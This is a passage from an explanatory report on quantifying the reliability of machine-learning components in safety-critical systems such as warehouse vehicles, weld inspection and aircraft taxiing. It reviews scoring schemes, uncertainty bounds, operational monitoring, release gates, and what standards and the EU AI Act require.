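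The protocol covers six attributes. The organisers measure performance and uncertainty on the same test images and use separate data for each of the other four. To measure robustness, for instance, the organisers blur, brighten, darken, rotate and shift the images within the limits of intended use. To measure monitoring, they mix in images that are too poor to judge and check whether the component can pick them out. They convert the results to a common scale, adjust the scale so that a good solution, with an error rate of around 3%, gets about 90 points out of 100 for most attributes, and take a weighted average:

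$$\text{score} = 0.30\,P + 0.15\,U + 0.25\,R + 0.20\,M + 0.05\,G + 0.05\,D$$

P stands for performance, U for the quality of the component's uncertainty estimates, R for robustness, M for monitoring, G for generalization to new types of weld, and D for how well the component handles gradual drift in the images. The organisers tested the formula on invented solutions. A solution that always answers "unknown" gets about 10 points, and one that passes every weld gets a very low score.

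The cost of 3,000 has less influence on the total than its size suggests. In the printed formulas, the costs determine 40% of the performance attribute, which makes up 30% of the score. They also enter some of the other attributes, mostly with small weights. The formula for uncertainty seems to reverse the stated priorities. The text gives defective welds a weight of 0.8 and good welds 0.2, but the equation beneath it swaps them.

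### How an average hides a failure

Here are two invented inspection components, scored with the weights from the challenge:

| Attribute | Weight | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Uncertainty | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Monitoring | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Generalization | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Drift | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
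| **Weighted average** | | **0.83** | **0.80** |
| **Minimum** | | **0.40** | **0.80** |

Suppose the factory's safety analysis requires a monitoring score of at least 0.70, because a component that judges unreadable photographs may pass a dangerous weld. Component A fails this requirement but has the higher average because its other scores compensate. The protocol describes no rule that would prevent this.

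A minimum rule sets the total equal to the lowest attribute score, so A gets 0.40 and B gets 0.80. High scores then can't make up for a low one, but the rule ignores improvements in all but the weakest attribute, and an unimportant attribute can determine the result. With a veto, the factory instead sets a threshold for each attribute that matters for safety, rejects any component that falls below one, and uses the average only to rank the rest. This excludes A regardless of its other scores.

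The threshold must apply to the score that measures the hazard. In the challenge, robustness is itself a weighted average of scores for blur (0.3), brightness (0.3), rotation (0.2) and shifts (0.2). A component that scores 0.30 on blur and 1 on everything else gets 0.79 for robustness, and would pass a robustness threshold of 0.70. If blur is the hazard, it needs its own threshold. A careful team would also compare the threshold with a lower confidence bound on the score, since a score of 0.72 from a few dozen images may be due to luck.

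Mattioli and Sohier's team point out that a weighted sum assumes the criteria are independent, when they often interact, and they list the minimum as one alternative to a weighted average. The welding attributes overlap because the organisers simulate drift with gradually stronger image disturbances, so a component that performs badly on disturbed images can lose points for both robustness and drift.

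For such cases they suggest the Choquet integral, which gives weights to combinations of criteria as well as to single ones. Suppose a component scores 0.9 for performance and 0.4 for monitoring, and each criterion alone has a weight of 0.3 while both together have a weight of 1. The component scores at least 0.4 on both criteria and a further 0.5 on performance alone, so the total is 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. This is lower than the plain average of 0.65 because the Choquet integral penalises the imbalance, though it still counts the better score. However, the assessors have to justify more weights. Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI*, based the aggregation on tropical algebra, in which taking the minimum or maximum replaces addition.

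### Which numbers later events can contradict

A failure probability is a prediction. If the warehouse detector misses fewer than 1.5% of obstacles, it should miss no more than about 150 of the next 10,000. If it missed 250 under the same conditions, that would show the claim was wrong, provided that someone can establish which obstacles it missed.

A single event cannot test a confidence score in the same way. If a claim with 96% confidence proves false, it may be one of the 4% of such claims expected to be false. Testing the method requires many claims with known outcomes, to see whether about 96% of those given this score are true. Graydon and Holloway point out that accidents are rare and that companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential, so there are few records of claims and their outcomes.

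Component A's score of 0.83 depends partly on weights that express what somebody considers important, so later events could show that its attribute scores were wrong but not that the weights were. If the factory moved 0.10 of the weight from performance to monitoring, A would drop to 0.77 and B would stay at 0.80. Two assessors can therefore agree on every measurement and still rank the components differently. Mattioli and Sohier's team accept that trustworthiness cannot be measured in the strict sense, because there is no reference quantity to compare it with.

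A composite score can be tested if its weights are real costs. A factory that knows the cost of a missed defect, a false alarm and a manual inspection can estimate a component's average cost per weld and later compare that estimate with its accounts. The challenge's table of costs could be used this way, but the challenge's final score converts those costs to another scale and combines them with five other attributes.

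## How is the measure kept valid once the system is in use?

A failure estimate applies to one version of a system, under one pattern of use, with failures identified by one oracle (the method for deciding whether the system has failed). The probability of failure on demand combines how often each demand x occurs, P(x), with whether the system fails on it, F(x). A change after release can invalidate the estimate by altering P(x) or F(x), or by making the oracle less accurate.

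### What each change damages

| Change | What it damages | What the team can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network, new prompt, updated library | F(x), the system's behaviour on each input | The profile of use and the labelled test scenes |
| More night work | P(x), the frequency of each input | The miss rates by day and at night, with new weights |
| A condition missing from the tests, such as wet floors | Both, because nobody has a miss rate for it | The rates for the old conditions |
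| A new labelling rule or a new model as judge | The count of failures | Stored outputs, which the team can judge again |

Changes to F(x) are easy to overlook when the network itself has not changed. If an updated library shrinks camera images slightly differently, the warehouse detector receives different pixels and may miss different obstacles. Changing the oracle can also change the failure rate, even if the system stays the same. For instance, the rate falls if the team starts counting only misses within five metres of the vehicle.

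*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* (2018) distinguishes three sources of uncertainty about a model's output: the limits of the model itself, poor input such as a blurred image, and use outside the conditions for which engineers trained and validated the model. Retraining affects the model's limits, a dirty lens degrades the input, and moving the detector to an outdoor yard takes it outside its intended scope. The scheme doesn't cover changes to the oracle, so a team has to track those separately.

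### A bound for the situation at hand

Reliability averaged over a year of use is little help to a vehicle that has to choose its speed in the next second. To support such decisions, researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering developed uncertainty wrappers. A wrapper is a separate program that treats a trained model as a black box and adds to each output an estimate of the probability that the output is wrong.

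*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how the wrapper works. Engineers first list conditions that could make the input harder, such as rain or a dirty lens, and choose a way to measure each, such as a rain sensor. A learning algorithm then builds a decision tree that sorts past inputs by these conditions into groups with similar error rates. The engineers run the model on fresh data that represent its intended use, count the errors in each group, and calculate an upper confidence bound on each group's error rate. In operation, the wrapper measures the conditions, finds the matching group and reports its bound. A second part of the wrapper checks whether the system is within its intended scope, for instance by its GPS position.

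If day and night were the only groups, the warehouse detector's wrapper would output the 97.5% bounds from the test scenes, which are 0.27% by day and 3.4% at night. The vehicle could slow down whenever the bound exceeds 1%.

Small groups have high bounds however well the model does on them. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applied the method to classifying blood cells, used a confidence level of 99%, and removed groups with fewer than 200 data points for lymphocytes and fewer than 50 for other cells. Even with no errors, a group of 200 has a 99% bound of 2.3%, and a group of 50 has one of 8.8%. Finer groups describe the situation better, but they need much more data and create more chances for a bound to be wrong. If a tree has 20 groups with a 99% bound for each, the engineers can be sure only that all 20 bounds hold in at least 80% of repeated calibrations.

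The tree also makes the bound change abruptly between groups. A pedestrian at 14.9 metres may fall into one group and one at 15.1 metres into another with a very different bound. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on simulated street scenes. All of them made the changes less abrupt, but they were harder to interpret and slower to run, and the estimates were better in some respects and worse in others. The bound also applies to the group as a whole. Even if the detector nearly always misses crouching people, who are rare among the night scenes, the wrapper will still report 3.4% for a scene with a crouching person.

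### One limit for misses, scope and labels

The estimate for a component should account for its wrapper's warnings, since they can prevent harm, as well as the chance that somebody uses the component outside its scope and the errors in its test labels. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) combines all of these in one calculation.

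Their example is a component that looks for stop signs on public streets in Germany. It does harm if it overlooks a sign and gives no warning that it might be wrong. The target is at most 0.2% of signs, with 99.99% confidence. In simpler notation, the requirement is

$$(q + \ell)\,(1 - s - w) \;+\; s\,(1 - g) \;\le\; 0.002$$

Here q is the upper confidence bound on the miss rate in the tests, and ℓ is the share of wrong labels. The share of use outside the intended scope is s, the share of misses that trigger a warning is w, and the share of out-of-scope use that the system detects is g. (The exact factor would be (1 − s)(1 − w), but the difference is negligible when s is small.)

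Kläs and colleagues make two pessimistic assumptions. The first is that the component fails every time it works outside its scope, since nobody can test a representative sample of everything that lies outside. The other is that every wrong label hides a real miss. The table shows how high the bound q may be as they add each item to the argument:

| Included in the argument | Limit on q, perfect labels | Limit on q, 0.1% wrong labels |
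|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 0.05% of use out of scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Warnings for at least 30% of misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| GPS detects 49.5% of out-of-scope use | 0.25% | 0.15% |

Label errors reduce the number of signs the component is allowed to miss. With 100,000 test images and nothing else in the argument, it must miss fewer than 149 signs if the labels are perfect, but fewer than 64 if one label in 1,000 is wrong. Paying people to check labels may therefore strengthen the argument more than improving the network.

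The share of use that is out of scope grows over time, as vehicles cross borders and authorities redesign signs. Kläs and colleagues use fleet data and expert judgement to estimate this share as a function of time, and 0.05% is its value at one moment. The test result is therefore, in effect, valid only for a limited time. Once the share reached 0.2%, a system without warnings or GPS could not meet the target, whatever its test result.

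The credit for warnings is harder to justify than it appears from the table. The 30% is a lower confidence bound on the share of missed signs that trigger a warning. Kläs and colleagues calculate it from about 200 missed signs, 85 of which triggered one. But 200 misses in 100,000 images give an upper bound of 0.26% on the miss rate, just above even the most generous limit. A better network would produce fewer misses, and so less evidence about the warnings. With 42 warnings for 100 misses, the lower bound would drop to about 25%. All of these figures are illustrative, and the researchers had not yet tried the argument on a real system.

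### A separate record for each situation

The stop-sign calculation uses evidence gathered before release. *CUBICS* adds evidence from operation, for example from a component that runs alongside the real system without controlling anything. It counts successes and failures separately for each situation, such as a rainy night.

A vehicle's sensors cannot always identify its situation with certainty. If they indicate an 80% probability of rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. Subjective logic then turns the counts into opinions, each consisting of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 steps, the estimates approached the true failure rates but remained more uncertain in the rare situations.

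The main experiment used a YOLOv12 object detector and BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 annotated driving images. The researchers sorted the 10,000 validation images by weather and time of day and counted how many of the people in them the detector found:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
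| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure hides the poor result in fog. *CUBICS* treats fog at dawn or dusk mainly as a situation that needs more testing, but the counts already suggest a weakness. If the 22 people were independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 8% to 45%, well below the rate on clear days. However, they may come from only a few images, which would make the evidence weaker.

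Estimating each situation separately and combining the results gives the same overall estimate as pooling all the counts, 65.3%, but with 21 times the uncertainty. *CUBICS* calls the pooled figure potentially overconfident, which is fair if the mix of situations in use differs from the mix in the data or is poorly known. For the mix in the data, a pooled count is a sound estimate as long as the cases are independent. Separate counts are useful when the mix changes, because the team can reweight them without new tests.

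Recording evidence under the wrong situation can quickly distort the estimate for a situation with few cases. *CUBICS* moved part of the clear-day evidence into other situations to imitate a faulty weather sensor, and the estimates drifted towards the clear-day rate. Moving 1% of it, about 42 people, into fog at dawn or dusk would roughly double the estimated detection rate there, from 25% to 51%. The paper reports that uncertainty rises as misplaced evidence accumulates, but by its own formula uncertainty should fall, here from 0.083 to 0.030, because the fog record now contains more cases. A team would then overestimate both the detection rate in fog and how certain that rate is.

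*CUBICS* also gives old observations the same weight as new ones. If the detector had 10,000 successes in a situation before its lens became scratched, the estimate would not change much until after a long run of failures. Despite its purpose, the experiment used a labelled data set instead of data from operation. In a real fleet, somebody would have to establish how many people the detector had missed.

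### Indicators tied to a model of risk

A small change in a component's failure rate may barely affect how dangerous the system is, or it may matter a great deal. To tell these cases apart, Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, connect measurements from operation to a model of the whole system's risk. They are particularly concerned with practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safety measures to get more work done, and the system looks as safe as before until something goes wrong.

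Their example is a taxiing aircraft with a neural network, much like the one that Asaadi and colleagues studied. A diagram links initiating events, such as obscured runway markings, to a hazard, straying too far from the centreline, and then to its consequence, leaving the runway. The diagram places barriers between these events. One is meant to disengage the neural network when it can no longer be trusted, and another is emergency braking. Each event has a probability of occurring, and each barrier has a probability of working.

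A safety indicator consists of a quantity to measure, a threshold, and a period or number of operations over which to measure it. For the barrier that disengages the network, Denney and Pai allow at most 2 failures in 10 taxi runs under the stated conditions. Before release, the barrier had failed in 8 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated probability of working was 75%.

Suppose operators then let the aircraft stray further before disengaging the network, to free the runway sooner, and the barrier fails by its original definition in 4 of 10 runs. With a Beta distribution, the estimated probability that the barrier works falls to 30/42, or 71%. The estimated probability of obscured markings rises from 5% to 6.7%. Feeding both estimates into the risk model raises the probability of leaving the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, a factor of 1.49, which is still in the "low" risk category. If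 the operators also delay emergency braking, the probability rises to 24 in 100,000, fifteen times the approved level. The system can therefore violate the safety target before any aircraft has left the runway.

The numbers are invented, but they show how little ten runs can establish. A barrier that still works 75% of the time would exceed the threshold of two failures in 47% of ten-run periods, and would fail four or more times in 22% of them. Operators will soon ignore an alarm that goes off about half the time when nothing has changed. The calculation uses only average values in the risk model, so the ratio of 1.49 includes no estimate of this uncertainty. Denney and Pai plan to add one.

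The example also counts the ten runs in two incompatible ways. For the barrier, it counts the six runs without a failure as successful disengagements, which means that the barrier had to act in all ten. But it counts the markings as obscured only in the four runs that failed. The ratio should be about 2.1 if the barrier had to act ten times, or about 1.7 if it had to act four times and failed each time. To update a model from operational counts, a team has to record how often a barrier had to act as well as how often it failed.

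Denney and Pai also define when a set of indicators and a safety argument are consistent. They use one procedure to extract the indicators from an argument and another to build the outline of an argument around a set of indicators. Building an outline from a set of indicators and then extracting its indicators must return the same set. Extracting the indicators from an argument and then building an outline from them must produce nothing that the original argument lacks, although the original may contain further reasoning. Consistency therefore requires that every indicator has a role in the argument and that every measurable claim in the argument is monitored. The definition does not yet cover changes to the barriers.

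### Confidence that drops at the first violation

Adding new counts to old ones makes an estimate slow to react. For the cone detector that Herd and Heinemann examined, three failures in ten new observations would lower the belief based on the test counts only slightly, from 0.956 to 0.955. Their method departs from Bayes' theorem to make confidence fall faster.

A monitor checks ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Three violations in ten frames give a belief of 7/12, or 0.58, that the detector is meeting the monitor's limit, a disbelief of 3/12, or 0.25, and an uncertainty of 2/12. The method first merges this opinion with the existing opinion about the detector's performance, as it would any new evidence. It then moves part of the belief in the claim to disbelief, and moves more when the disbelief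 from the monitor is higher. If there are no violations, confidence grows gradually.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues tried this in simulated construction zones. When the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them, belief in the claim dropped at once and recovered slowly. In a short night-time run, much of the uncertainty remained because there were few frames to learn from.

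This is useful as an alarm, but the result is no longer a probability that anyone could check against later failures, because each violation counts twice, as evidence and as a penalty. The monitor's limit is also much looser than the claim it supports. The detector found 95.7% of cones in the tests. If it now missed 40% of the cones in every frame, the monitor would record no violations, and confidence in the claim would keep growing. The method assumes that successive sets of ten frames are independent, but a cone hidden in one set may well be hidden in the next.

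### How much evidence survives a new version

The most cautious response to a new version is to discard the old evidence. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) reports that, under IEC 61508, experience from earlier use counts only if it concerns an identical system under identical conditions. They object that a small change rarely ruins reliability, so the old record is still relevant, though somewhat less so. Discarding it also creates a lot of work, because a team that retrains its detector every month and needs 2,995 demands without a failure for a bound of 1 in 1,000 would have to collect them again every month.

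Discounting the evidence requires a statement about how the versions are related. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, ask the assessor for a confidence c that the new version is no worse than the old. If the old version is known to fail with probability p, the expected failure probability of the untested new version can be as high as

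$$1 - c\,(1-p)$$

With c = 90% and p = 0.1%, this is 10.1%. Almost all of it comes from the 10% doubt, because the assessor's statement doesn't rule out that a worse version fails every time.

Testing soon removes such extreme possibilities. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails on at most 0.1% of demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The worst-case expected failure probability falls from 11.1% before testing to 0.51% after 10 demands without a failure and 0.104% after 1,000. An assessor with a uniform prior and no old version would get 8.3% after 10 such demands and 0.1% after 1,000, so the old version's record helps most early in testing. However long testing continues, the worst case cannot fall below 0.1% unless the assessor can also claim something about lower failure probabilities, such as a chance that the old version has no faults.

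Littlewood and colleagues prove that a common shortcut, using the old version's probability distribution as the prior for the new one, can be too optimistic even when the new version is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the old version has an expected failure probability of about 0.1%, and the new version passes 10,000 demands without a failure. The shortcut gives an expected failure probability of 0.0083%, while the true worst case is 0.0138%. This can happen because an improvement might turn a very bad system, which 10,000 demands would have exposed, into a moderately bad one that has a fair chance of passing them all.

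Salako and colleagues applied this reasoning to a self-driving car that moves from one city to another. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the car causes at most one fatal event per 100 million miles. With 90% prior confidence that the car is 100 times better than that, and no record from elsewhere, the car must drive 75.5 million miles without a fatality. A long fatality-free record in the old city can greatly reduce the miles needed in the new one. But beyond roughly 500 million miles in the old city, depending on the exact assumptions, further fatality-free miles there counterintuitively start to increase the requirement, which eventually grows without limit.

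This happens because, in the worst case that the assessor's statements allow, there is a small probability that the car is nearly perfect in the old city and bad in the new one. Each further clean mile in the old city makes it more plausible that the car is nearly perfect there, which also makes this combination more plausible. The assessor can avoid the effect only with evidence against the combination, such as an analysis of how the two cities differ.

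For a retrained network, the confidence c is hard to justify, because retraining can change the output for any input. Running both versions on the same scenes often gives only a little evidence. Suppose the old warehouse detector misses 6 of the 3,000 scenes and the new one misses 5, with 3 misses in common. Then the old version alone fails in 3 scenes and the new one alone in 2. With a uniform prior, the probability that the new version is no worse is only about 66%.

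### A fixed test as a release gate

Software teams usually rerun a set of tests whenever someone changes the code, and release the new version only if it passes. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) adapts this practice to learned models. A team sets a condition, such as the new model being at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one, together with an error tolerance and a required confidence. The system calculates how many labelled examples the test needs, reports whether each new model passes, and prompts the team to supply new examples once the old ones are used up.

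Examples wear out because every result tells the developers something about the test set. To measure the accuracy of one model to within one percentage point with 99.99% confidence, the basic method needs about 46,000 labels. For 32 models it needs 63,000 if the developers do not see the results, and 157,000 if they do. In the latter case each result can influence the next model, so 32 results allow 2³² different histories, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them:

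$$n = \frac{\ln 2^{32} - \ln 0.0001}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 156{,}955$$

With a tolerance of five points, 6,279 labels are enough. Renggli and colleagues also found ways to reduce the number up to 100-fold for some common conditions. But even a tolerance of one point is far too coarse for the warehouse detector, because it could not separate a miss rate of 0.2% from one of 1%.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, looked for a method that works with the smaller test sets common in medicine. Several of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which was considering how to let manufacturers update learned software in medical devices. Like Renggli and colleagues, they reveal only whether a modification passed. They aim to limit the probability of approving any unacceptable modification in the whole series. In a series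 of ten modifications, the team might have to run any of 1,023 tests, one for each possible history of passes and failures. Dividing a permitted error of 5% equally among these tests would leave only about 0.005% for each.

Their method passes the error allowance of each approved modification on to later tests and accounts for the tendency of successive versions to make similar mistakes. In their experiments, it kept the error rate within its limit and approved substantially more of the good modifications than earlier methods.

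If each new version is compared only with the one before it and may be slightly worse, quality can decline step by step while every update passes. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this bio-creep. For example, if each update may raise an obstacle detector's miss rate by 0.1 percentage points, the rate could rise from 0.6% to 1.6% after ten updates. In simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies without error-rate guarantees, while two policies with such guarantees kept it under control. A simple safeguard is to compare each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor.

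All these guarantees assume that the test examples still represent real use. The bio-creep study explicitly considers a constant population, and Renggli and colleagues note that their system cannot detect a shift in the data. A fixed gate is therefore good at catching changes in F(x) but cannot catch changes in P(x). If the warehouse moves most of its work to the night, a retrained detector could pass a gate with 90% daytime scenes and still be worse for the new schedule. The team can keep the old scenes for comparing versions, but it has to reweight them or add new ones to estimate the failure rate in use.

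### Failures that no monitor records

Most of these methods require the team to know when the system has failed. Nobody labels the scenes a vehicle encounters in use, so the team has to rely on signs of failure, such as a disagreement between two sensors, an emergency stop or a complaint.

The warehouse vehicle could log a camera miss whenever the radar detects an obstacle that the camera did not report. At the rates assumed earlier, the camera misses 580 of every 100,000 obstacles, and both sensors miss about 11. The log would contain 569 of the 580 misses, or 98%, enough to estimate the camera's failure rate well. But the 11 missing from the log are the ones in which the vehicle does not brake. A monitor that shares a weakness with the component it checks omits the most dangerous failures, and a high overall detection rate does not reveal this.

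The monitor can also deteriorate. If dust covers the radar, it detects fewer obstacles, so the log contains fewer camera misses and the camera seems to have improved. When recorded failures fall, engineers should therefore check the monitor before lowering the estimated failure rate. Detectors for out-of-scope inputs are even harder to check. Kläs and colleagues recommend using them but doubt that the more advanced ones can count towards a quantitative argument. Engineers can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm on familiar inputs, but they cannot measure how many unfamiliar inputs it catches because they have no representative sample of them.

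Someone has to review a random sample of recordings, including those in which nothing seemed to go wrong, to find out what the log omits. If a sample contains 3,000 obstacles and each was detected by at least one sensor, the 95% upper bound on joint misses is still 0.1%, nine times the assumed rate. The team would need about 27,000 obstacles without a joint miss to lower the bound to that rate, and it would have to restart the count after replacing either sensor.

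## Do safety standards and laws ask for such a measure?

The main safety standards limit how often a safety function may fail, but they rarely require anyone to measure how much the software contributes to those failures. Instead, they regulate how engineers develop the software. Newer documents on AI connect test results to a claim about the whole system, but they mostly let the manufacturer choose the numbers.

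### Why IEC 61508 does not count software failures

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of tolerable failure probabilities. An emergency stop at SIL 3, for example, may fail on between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 demands. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Concepts and Requirements* that these ranges apply to random hardware failures.

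Random hardware failures come from processes such as wear. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but a large number of relays fail at a fairly steady rate. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation. Programming errors belong in this category. *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes the standard's position that engineers can predict rates of random hardware failure with reasonable accuracy, but not systematic failures.

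The standard therefore leaves systematic failures out of the calculation. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, says this was deliberate and remains controversial. The standard instead uses "systematic capability", a non-numerical rating of how suitable a component is for a safety function at a given level. Developers achieve this rating through careful specification, design, testing, review and maintenance, as Silmetric's *Systematic Capability for Elements* (2014) explains.

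Software failures still have a rate when the inputs arrive unpredictably, which weakens the argument from systematic causes. In practice, though, nobody can work out this rate from the development methods. According to the consultancy exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the committee also reasoned that engineers can permanently fix a systematic failure by changing the design. This doesn't hold for a neural network, since retraining it to correct one error may cause others. The warehouse team will release its detector knowing that it will sometimes miss obstacles, so it makes little sense to leave those misses out of the calculation.

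IEC 61508 does allow a statistical approach in one place. An annex to its seventh part, published by IEC (2000), describes how to judge existing software, such as operating systems and compilers, from its record in use or from statistical tests. The annex is informative, which means that nobody has to follow it. It gives the number of demands without a failure needed for each level:

| Level | Tolerable probability of failure on demand | Demands needed, 95% confidence | Demands needed, 99% confidence |
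|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

These numbers come from applying the zero-failure rule to the strict end of each range. At the lenient end of SIL 3, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands would take about 3,000 demands without a failure.

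The conditions are essentially those of the binomial model, and a team may add up records from several sites only if the sites run the same software version and have similar operational profiles. The table does not apply to the warehouse detector because it missed six obstacles. The detector's upper bound of 0.39% would fall within the SIL 2 range, and the bound of about 1.5% for a vehicle with 40% night work would fall within SIL 1. Neither figure establishes a safety integrity level for the vehicle, because the levels apply to the whole safety function and also require systematic capability.

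Another calculation in the annex shows how far this guidance is from being practical for image recognition. For a shutdown system that depends on two measured variables, checking the thresholds to within 1% of each variable's range takes 100 × 100, or 10,000, uniformly distributed tests. With ten variables, the same calculation gives 10²⁰ tests, and a camera image has many thousands of variables.

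### How aviation replaces a rate with a process

Aviation has stricter numerical targets. Guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, says that a failure condition that would kill several people should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains one way to arrive at this figure. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. For none of these 100 conditions to be expected in the fleet's lifetime, each must have a probability of about one in a billion per hour.

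The targets cover failures of aircraft functions, whatever the cause. For software, developers usually follow DO-178C, which assigns each program a level according to how serious its failure could be. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". DO-178C also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as how often programmers find defects, because its drafters had no confidence in the available methods.

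EASA, the European aviation safety agency, says that for development errors, a target such as "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence in the development process. The FAA explains that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, so developers can use a disciplined process to minimise errors instead.

Rushby calls the result a conundrum, because the targets are failure rates but the software requirements are about correctness. DO-178B, the previous edition, had 66 objectives for level A, the highest, and 65 for level B, yet the tolerable failure rates for the two levels differ by a factor of 100. Level A also has stricter rules on independent checking, but nobody could calculate the factor of 100 from the lists of objectives.

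One way to resolve the conundrum is to ask how likely the software is to be perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Stricter development can make perfection more likely. If the software may be imperfect, its probability of failure on demand is

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{imperfect}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{imperfect})$$

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a program is imperfect, and an imperfect version would fail on 1 in 10,000 demands. The probability of failure on any given demand is then one in a million. Better development can lower the chance of imperfection even if nobody has seen the program fail.

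This does not work for the warehouse detector. Its six misses show that it is imperfect, so the first factor is 1 and the probability of failure is its failure rate. Better documents or reviews might lead to a better detector, but they cannot replace measuring that rate.

The process-based approach has a good record in conventional aircraft software. When Rushby was writing, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. He partly credits the industry's caution and its habit of investigating every accident, so the record does not show that the objectives alone are responsible. The record also predates the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software acted on readings from a faulty sensor. Rushby had warned that most software errors come from wrong requirements, and a program that meets wrong requirements perfectly can still be dangerous.

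EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) describes one acceptable way to comply for airborne software, but developers may propose another. The alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and needs the agency's approval. Statistical evidence is therefore not forbidden, but developers who propose it would have to show that it is equivalent to meeting objectives whose purpose, as Rushby notes, is often unstated.

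### What guidance for AI requires from tests

The documents written for autonomous machines and machine learning give test results a larger role. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a camera system that cannot recognise an unusual obstacle. The manufacturer chooses an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of harmful events, and a validation target, such as a number of hours driven without a harmful event. The evidence must support the claim that the vehicle's remaining risk is acceptable, but the standard does not set a maximum rate for all vehicles.

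ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. Engineers derive safety requirements for the AI system from those for the vehicle, then build an assurance argument that the AI system meets them. Test results support that argument alongside evidence about the data and the design. For the warehouse detector, engineers would start from a limit on how often the vehicle may fail to stop and derive a limit on how many obstacles the camera may miss.

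UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole product. It uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds attached to specific claims in the safety case. For a claim that the radar detects at least 99% of the objects the camera misses, the indicator could be the percentage of those objects it detects in operation. A value below the threshold would show that the claim is false or needs revision. UL 4600 requires this link between measurement and claim but does not set one acceptable failure rate for all products.

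AMLAS, a method from the University of York, focuses on the learned component. Engineers turn the system's safety requirements into requirements on the component's performance and robustness, and test the trained model on data its developers did not use. They then check that the component still meets its requirements after integration. The resulting argument about the component has to fit into the safety case for the whole system, but AMLAS does not produce a failure probability for that system.

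EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning adds "learning assurance" to the usual development process. Applicants define the conditions in which the component will operate, set performance measures and test the model on separate data. They also have to provide quantified bounds on how well the model's performance carries over to new data. These bounds are closer to a measure of reliability than anything in DO-178C, but they apply to the model's average error rather than its failure rate per flight hour.

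### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act applies to many more products than these standards do. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand.

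The Act therefore requires numbers, but it does not specify what values they should have, how confident the provider must be in them, or how to sample the tests. The warehouse team could declare an accuracy of 99.8% from its 3,000 scenes without mentioning that the figure falls to about 99.4% when 40% of the work is at night.

Harmonised standards are meant to fill in such details. If a provider follows them, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, though the provider may also show compliance in other ways. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline, and the European Commission gave the lack of standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists,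 such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

### A proposal to certify by random sampling

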